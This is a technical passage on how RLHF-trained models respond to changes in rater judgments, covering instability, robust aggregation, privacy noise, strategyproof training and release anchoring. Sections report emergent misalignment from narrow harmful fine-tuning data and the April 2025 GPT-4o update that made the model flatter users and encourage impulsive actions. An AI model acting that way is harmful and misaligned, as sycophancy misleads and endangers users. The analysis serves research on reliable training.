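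*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more instability when $\beta$ is small. The ideal regularised policy may spread its probability over many correct answers in a way the network can't reproduce. With a small $\beta$, training then favours policies that nearly always give one correct answer, because a network can easily learn them. If several answers are equally good, the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns to give. The smooth formula for the optimal policy may therefore poorly predict what training produces.

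Differences between runs make it hard to measure the effect of a changed reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three random seeds for each. Behavioural dependence, the measure of interest, was $+0.046$, $-0.070$ and $+0.110$ with the accuracy reward, and $+0.080$, $+0.110$ and $+0.063$ with the faithful reasoning reward. The averages differ by about 0.06, but two runs with the accuracy reward differ by 0.18. A developer who trained one model with each reward could have concluded that either reward produced more dependence, depending on the seeds.

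Reward models vary from run to run as well. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten versions of a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons. The ten shared a frozen network and differed only in their final layer, so they probably disagreed less than ten fully separate models would have. Even so, the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between two answers' scores, which is what affects the policy, also varied substantially. If one reward model puts A ahead by 1 point and another puts B ahead by 1, a policy with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference gives A 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always gives A in the first case and B in the second.

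Banerjee and colleagues also trained 80 policies with a standard method in each of seven setups. Depending on the setup, between 18 and 48 per cent of the policies scored below the reference model they started from. But all the policies in a setup learned from the same source of rewards, so their spread shows how noisy policy training is, not how much policies would differ if each learned from its own reward model.

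### When the mixture of training data shifts

Some of the clearest abrupt changes occur in pretraining, before any rater is involved. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the facts when the share was 30 per cent or less, but 80 per cent of them when it was 40 per cent. Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20 per cent, a smaller model had still memorised almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

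Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity, which is best used for whatever reduces the overall error most. That is learning more about web text until the biographies' share of the data passes a threshold, when it becomes learning the biographies. The best allocation jumps when the two uses are equally valuable, just as the best action does in Xu's theorem. A small model might likewise learn nothing from a rare topic in its preference data until that topic became common enough, but Gu and colleagues studied only the learning of facts and simple reasoning.

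Fine-tuning can also produce large changes from a small share of bad data. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the effect depends on the fraction of training data that is incorrect. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when 10 per cent of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. But the paper compared this model with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the decline. The decline between 0 and 10 per cent could also be steep but continuous.

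There is probably no general threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) shows that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. Removing 20 per cent of the bad examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Wu's targeted label flips suggest that the choice of examples also matters in preference data.

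### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a deployed model changing after its feedback signals changed is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

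The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

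If a policy is steep, several changes that are harmless alone could be harmful together. In an invented example, a balanced answer leads a flattering one by 0.3 in reward, $\beta$ is 0.02 and the reference is uniform. A change that reduces the lead by 0.2 leaves the balanced answer with a probability of 99.3 per cent, so a test of that change alone would find almost nothing. Two such changes together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and the balanced answer's probability falls to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals or measured how far the behaviour moved, so we can't tell from this case whether a small change in reward was responsible.

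The case also differs from a change in rater opinion because OpenAI changed the aggregation rule, while the profile of preferences may have stayed the same. It gave weight to a new group, ordinary users, who rated single replies instead of choosing between two. The reward would have changed even if every paid rater and every user had kept the same views. A limit on how far each rater can move the model doesn't cover this, because it assumes a fixed rule. Xu's bound for several reward models also assumes fixed weights on those models.

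A smoother policy might have made the change less sudden, but the behaviour would still have moved in the same direction. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

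## How can developers test for jumps and limit them, and at what cost?

Comparing one finished model with another doesn't show how steeply behaviour depends on the raters. To find that out, a developer has to change some of the judgments on purpose and train again:

1. Choose one behaviour and measure it as a frequency, such as the share of replies that give doses when users ask about combining two medicines. Sample the replies in the same way as the product does, because always giving the most probable answer can create a jump by itself.
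2. Pick a share of the raters and reverse their judgments on that topic only. Random flips across the whole dataset partly cancel out, so they understate a real change of opinion.
3. Retrain with several random seeds for each share, and do several runs with no change at all. Draw a new set of raters for each run.
4. Plot the behaviour against the share, with a separate point for every run.
5. Compare the slope with the spread among the unchanged runs. Where the curve is steepest, repeat the test with smaller steps.

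Recording the fitted rewards also helps developers find where a jump arises. If the rewards change smoothly while the behaviour jumps, the jump arises in policy training. If the rewards jump as well, it arises earlier, for example when developers replace each split among raters with the majority's label.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 raters have judged the medical question and 525 of them prefer answer A, which gives doses. The developer changes up to 40 of those preferences from A to B, with five runs at each step. The table shows the average share of replies that give doses for three imaginary models.

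| Raters switched | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 49% | 77% | 88% |
| 20 | 53% | 60% | 88% |
| 30 | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 40 | 51% | 23% | 12% |

(Model 2 follows the earlier formula for a KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 0.05$. Model 3 standardises scores within each prompt, with $\beta = 1$. The table leaves out the noise in both.)

If unchanged runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 3.8 points. Model 1's averages never differ by more than 5 points, so the test has detected no change beyond noise. Model 1 may still be responding to its raters, because a proportional policy would have fallen by only 4 points over the whole range, too little for this test to detect.

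Models 2 and 3 both change by far more than the noise. To tell them apart, the developer tries 22, 24, 26 and 28 switched raters. Model 2 gives doses in 56, 52, 48 and 44 per cent of replies, so smaller steps produce smaller changes. Model 3 still falls from 88 to 12 per cent between 24 and 26 switched raters. It either jumps or changes so steeply that no panel of this size could distinguish the change from a jump.

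Averaging across runs can hide a jump, because the threshold may fall in a slightly different place in each run. For example, three of the five Model 3 runs with 24 switched raters might give doses 88 per cent of the time and the other two 12 per cent. The average of 58 per cent would look like a point on a smooth curve, although none of the five models would give doses at close to that rate.

The main cost of testing for jumps is repeating the training runs. If results have standard deviation $s$ across runs, it takes $8s^2/D^2$ runs of each kind for a difference of $D$ to be twice its standard error, and about double that number to detect the difference reliably. In the experiments described earlier on whether models admit failure, $s$ was 0.19 without a KL penalty and 0.09 with one. A 10-point change ($D = 0.1$) would therefore need at least 29 runs of each kind without the penalty and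 7 with it. Reusing the same seeds may not help, since rounding errors alone produced a similar spread in those experiments. A cheaper test retrains only the reward model and calculates the ideal policy from its scores, but it misses any jump that arises in policy training.

Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment comes close to such a curve, with three seeds at each flip rate. The standard deviation between seeds never exceeded 1.8 points, so the fall in DPO's win rate is real. But the flip rate changed in steps of 10 points, which is too coarse to rule out a jump, and a win rate measures general quality rather than behaviour on one topic.

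### Limiting each rater's pull

The median lets one rater in 101 reverse the outcome. Allouah and colleagues repair it by adding a penalty for scores far from zero:

$$\text{QrMed}_L = \arg\min_z \left( \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n| \right),$$

where $\theta_n$ is rater $n$'s score for an answer. Each rater pulls the result towards their own score with a force of at most 1, while the penalty pulls it back to zero with a force of $z/L$. Removing a rater changes the total force by at most 1, so the result moves by at most $L$.

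If every score is $+1$ or $-1$, the result is $L$ times the majority's lead in votes, up to a maximum of 1. With $L = 0.01$, if 51 raters give $+1$ and 50 give $-1$, the result is 0.01, and if one of the 51 switches sides, it falls only to $-0.01$. However, if there are just ten raters and they all give $+1$, the result is only 0.1.

A fixed $L$ limits how much each rater can move the score, so the number of raters needed to reverse it stays the same as the panel grows. With $L = 0.01$ and a panel of 10,000, a lead of 100 votes gives the maximum score of $+1$. If 100 raters, or 1 per cent of the panel, then switch to the other side, the score falls to $-1$. To prevent this, the developer has to lower $L$ as the panel grows. With $L = 1/n$ for $n$ raters and scores of $\pm1$, the regularised median is the mean.

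Allouah and colleagues' full algorithm, Mehestan, also handles raters who use different scales. They proved that reasonable methods that rescale each rater's scores separately can't always recover a preference that everyone shares. For example, a rater who has seen only terrible answers would give the least bad one the top score. Mehestan therefore compares how two raters scored the same answers, uses this to find a common scale, and then takes the regularised median for each answer, limiting each rater's effect at every stage.

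Mehestan guarantees both bounded influence and a weak form of unanimity. It recovers the shared preference if any two raters have both scored some pair of answers and each told them apart, and if every answer has more than

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest difference between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero difference}}\right)^2$$

raters. If the true scores are $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, this means 1,280 raters per answer with $L = 0.1$ and 12,800 with $L = 0.01$. Preference datasets for language models come nowhere near this, because most answers get one or two judgments.

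Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is fundamental, but part of it is. Suppose $m$ raters all prefer A to B and then reverse one at a time. A's lead must go from at least 1 to at most $-1$, and each reversal moves it by at most $4L$, so $m$ must be at least $1/(2L)$. When $L = 0.1$, this minimum is 5 raters, while the theorem requires more than 80 even with two answers, so a better algorithm might need far fewer than 80.

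In simulations with 150 voters and 300 alternatives, setting $L$ to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and it helped when some voters were malicious. When voters had scored very few alternatives, a simpler method did better than Mehestan, which had too few shared scores to find a common scale.

### Solidago in use

The video-rating platform Tournesol uses an adapted version of Mehestan in its Solidago pipeline. Hoang and colleagues report that in 2024 the pipeline was combining over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos by more than 10,000 active users. It first fits a separate set of scores for each user, with the regularised Bradley-Terry model from Fageot and colleagues, so even a user who has made hundreds of comparisons has limited influence on any one video.

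Tournesol sets the limit $L$ to 0.1. The limit matters a lot because each video appears in only about 11 comparisons on average. If three users have rated a video, its score can't exceed 0.3, which is 29 on the displayed scale from $-100$ to $100$, even if all three think it is the best video on the site. In simulations, a looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

A limit per account is little use if one person can open thousands of accounts. Solidago therefore bases voting rights on trust, which users get from an email address at certain domains or from other users who vouch for them. Accounts may also receive votes beyond what their trust justifies, but the extra votes on any video can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted total.

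Tournesol also replaces the median with the 20th percentile, to favour videos that nearly everyone likes over videos that divide people. For the medical question, this would let a minority veto an answer. If 70 per cent of raters score answer A at $+1$ and 30 per cent at $-1$, the median is $+1$ and the 20th percentile is $-1$. The veto is valuable when the 30 per cent have noticed a danger, but it would also let them suppress a harmless answer they dislike.

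### Noise for privacy

A simple way to make training private is to flip some labels at random before anyone uses them. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method called randomised response, which leaves each label unchanged with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ this is 73 per cent, and a 60–40 split becomes about 55–45. The developer knows the flip rate and can undo this shrinkage on average, but the correction also magnifies the sampling error, so it takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons to get the same precision as with unflipped labels.

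Randomised response doesn't make behaviour less steep. If 2 per cent of raters switch, the estimated share still moves by 2 points on average after the correction. The noise hides individual raters, but a sizeable minority keeps its normal influence, whether it is right or wrong. Randomised response delays a justified change only because the developer needs more data to be sure of it.

Protecting each label separately isn't enough when one rater supplies many of them, as *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If someone judges 50 pairs and the developer wants $\varepsilon = 1$ for all of that person's labels together, the simplest solution is to set $\varepsilon = 0.02$ for each label. Each label then has only a 50.5 per cent chance of staying unchanged, and the developer needs about 10,000 times as much data. The paper proposes a more accurate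 method, but proves that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Prompts and answers may be sensitive, as well as labels. Developers who want to protect all three typically add noise during training, according to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026). The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, shrinks each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total. In Bradley-Terry training, a label that conflicts with the model's prediction produces a larger gradient than one that matches it, other things being equal. The shrinking therefore mostly reduces the influence of raters who disagree with the model, including those who are right.

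Voting rules lose some of their axioms when they are made private. A private rule must give every answer some chance, so it can't always choose the Condorcet winner. A weaker requirement is that the Condorcet winner be at least $\alpha$ times as likely as any other answer. Suppose A beats B by one vote, so that one rater can make B the winner. The ratio of A's probability to B's must then be at least $\alpha$ before that rater switches and at most $1/\alpha$ afterwards. Privacy lets one rater change each probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The ratio can therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, so $\alpha$ can't exceed $e^\varepsilon$. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) shows that a private rule can reach this limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten answers, the weaker requirement guarantees the winner a probability of only 11 per cent, though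 a rule can give a clear winner much more.

*Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) presents three classes of private voting rules and checks them against probabilistic versions of the Condorcet, Pareto and monotonicity axioms. *Differentially Private Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2024) finds that every axiom it considers conflicts with privacy.

### Losses that discount surprising labels

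Some methods try to find the wrong labels and correct for them. FA-DPO, developed by Xu and colleagues, estimates the probability $e$ that each label is flipped, using features such as the lengths of the two answers. The loss then replaces $q$, the model's probability that a rater would choose the recorded answer, with $(1-e)q + e(1-q)$. When $e$ is above one half, training pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

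This works well on the kind of error it assumes. In the experiment with patterned flips, where DPO's accuracy fell sharply, FA-DPO still reached 70.8 per cent on UltraFeedback and 98.8 per cent on HH_Golden with 40 per cent of labels flipped. It also takes about as much computation as DPO. The theory is less reassuring, because under one theorem training recovers the right policy if the estimated flip probabilities are right, and under another the method learns the flip probabilities if the policy is right.

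Correcting for flips can make behaviour steeper. Suppose a developer assumes that a share $e$ of all labels are flipped. If a share $p$ of recorded labels favour A, the fitted share is

$$q = \frac{p-e}{1-2e},$$

with a slope of $1/(1-2e)$. With $e = 0.3$ the slope is 2.5, and a 70–30 split becomes unanimity. That is correct if the 30 per cent are slips. If they are honest dissenters, the correction has removed them from the data entirely.

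RW-DPO, a method from Luo and colleagues, gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A comparison that matches the model's preference keeps a weight of 1. One that strongly conflicts with it gets less, and at a weight of 0 the method treats the label as reversed. In their language-model experiment, the win rate rose from 53.4 to 53.7 to 55.1 per cent as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent. But the method also reduced the weight of 11 to 13 per cent of the unflipped labels.

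A developer wants a flat curve if the flips are mistakes, but if 30 per cent of raters have really changed their minds, a flat curve means the model has failed to respond. Both methods look for labels that fit badly with the others, and the first raters to notice a problem produce such labels. RW-DPO also starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which has to point in roughly the right direction. Luo and colleagues warn that flips by a minority of raters can break this starting point if the flips depend on some feature of the answers.

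### Training that rewards honest reports

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to steer the model towards what they want. The paper proves that under one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

If a training method is fully strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, its average reward can be as low as $1/k$ of the best achievable with $k$ raters. For 100 raters, that is 1 per cent. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies a theorem much like Gibbard's, which leaves only rules that follow one voter or choose between two outcomes. A rule that follows one voter does badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and a rule that chooses between two outcomes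 does badly if neither is any good.

They then propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, an approximately strategyproof method. It fits a linear reward for each rater, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable weights that fit the data. It requires the developer to be able to adjust every feature independently, for example making answers blunter without making them shorter. This may well be impossible for features such as helpfulness and caution.

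With $d$ features and $n$ judgments per rater, what a rater can gain by lying shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss in average reward is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. For the second term to be no larger than the first, each rater must supply about $k^3$ judgments, or a million each for 100 raters. This is an upper bound, so in practice the method may need far fewer.

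The method is strategyproof but not smooth. When raters are almost evenly split on a feature, one rater's change of mind can reverse its median weight, and the method has no KL penalty to soften the effect on the policy. A minority has little influence on such a feature, whether it is right or mistaken. Once a justified change has persuaded just over half of the raters, it takes effect all at once.

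### Recent judgments

Training on old judgments slows the model's response to every change in raters' opinions, because ordinary methods treat the difference between old and new labels as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) proposed NS-DPO in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. It multiplies the loss on each judgment by $\gamma^{\text{age}}$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With monthly data and $\gamma = 0.95$, a judgment loses half its weight in about 13.5 months.

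Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A for 100 months, and then the share drops to 40 per cent. With equal weights, it takes another 100 months for the pooled share to fall to one half. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it takes 14 months. But this month's judgments then carry about five times as much weight as under equal weighting, so a recent mistake or a badly chosen panel also does more damage.

Son and colleagues simulated drift by labelling older and newer data with different reward models, then trained Llama-2-7B on the result. NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 points more accurately than methods that ignore time, and did about as well as DPO when preferences hadn't changed. But for one of the datasets, they set $\gamma$ using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Their guaranteed bound on lost reward also shrinks more slowly with the number of judgments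 $n$, at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ compared with $n^{-1/2}$ when preferences are stable, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

Timestamps can partly solve the problem with robust losses. Labels that contradict the rest of the data are more likely to be mistakes if they are scattered over the years, and more likely to reflect new opinions if they are all recent.

### Staying close to the previous release

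A developer can also use the last release as the reference model, so that the KL penalty discourages sudden changes between versions. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee for any fixed reference policy. If one person's data can change each reward by at most $\Delta r$, a reply sampled from the ideal policy is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 2\Delta r/\beta$. This needs no added noise, because the policy already picks its replies at random.

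The guarantee is strong only if each label has little effect on the rewards. For linear rewards with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons that cover the features evenly, the $\varepsilon$ for each label is proportional to $d/(n\beta)$. With 100,000 comparisons, $\beta = 0.1$ and reward weights of length at most 1, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.017 for 10 features and 6.9 for 4,096. An $\varepsilon$ of 6.9 would let one label change a probability by a factor of almost 1,000. The privacy guarantee also weakens with each additional reply someone samples.

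This kind of anchor, used alone, slows the model's change but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes. If opinion stays the same and developers train every release on it again, each release adds $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log-odds of A. With 51 per cent of raters for A and $\beta = 1$, a model that starts at even odds gives A 98 per cent of the time after 100 releases.

A second penalty fixes this. Let $\beta_0$ be the penalty for leaving the original reference model and $\beta_1$ the penalty for leaving the last release. If $\ell_t$ is the log-odds of A in release $t$ and $\Delta$ the reward gap, the ideal next release has

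$$\ell_{t+1} = \frac{\beta_1 \ell_t + \beta_0 \ell_0 + \Delta}{\beta_0+\beta_1}.$$

The model now settles where it would have with $\beta_0$ alone, and each release covers a fraction $\beta_0/(\beta_0+\beta_1)$ of the remaining distance, which is a quarter when $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 3$.

Gradual change is reasonable for matters of taste but bad for newly discovered dangers. Suppose the share of raters who want the model to give drug doses drops from 54 to 5 per cent after a warning from the drug regulator. If the original reference model was equally likely to give doses or withhold them, the first release after the warning still gives them 35 per cent of the time, and the fourth 12 per cent.

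### The same changes under different methods

The table shows the probability of A under each of these methods for 1,000 raters with one judgment each. Initially, 540 prefer A. In one case 20 of those 540 switch to B, and in the other 440 do. For methods that use them, $\beta = 1$ and the original reference is uniform. For the medians, the probability of A is $(1+z)/2$, where $z$ is the median of scores of $\pm1$.

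| Method | Before | 20 switch | 440 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54% | 52% | 10% |
| Median | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Regularised median, $L = 0.01$ | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| Randomised response, $\varepsilon = 1$, corrected | 54%, give or take 3 | 52%, give or take 3 | 10%, give or take 3 |
| Correction for 30% flips | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| Recent judgments, $\gamma = 0.95$, 12 months later | 54% | 53% | 34% |
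| Two KL penalties, next release | 54% | 53.5% | 39% |

The two methods that react least to the 20 without ignoring them are also the slowest to follow the 440. The regularised median is meant to limit individual influence, but it reacts most to the 20 because an $L$ of 0.01 is too large for a panel of this size.

These calculations are the same whether the 20 are right or wrong. A developer who wants toxicologists to count for more on medical questions has to give their judgments more weight. Solidago already calculates a separate voting right for each user and video, but bases it on trust, not expertise. If the 20 are toxicologists and each of their judgments counts ten times, an ordinary reward model lowers A from 61 to 44 per cent when they switch, a fall of 17 points instead of 2 without the extra weight. Those 20 people can then shift the model just as far in the wrong direction when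 they are wrong, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert on which topic.
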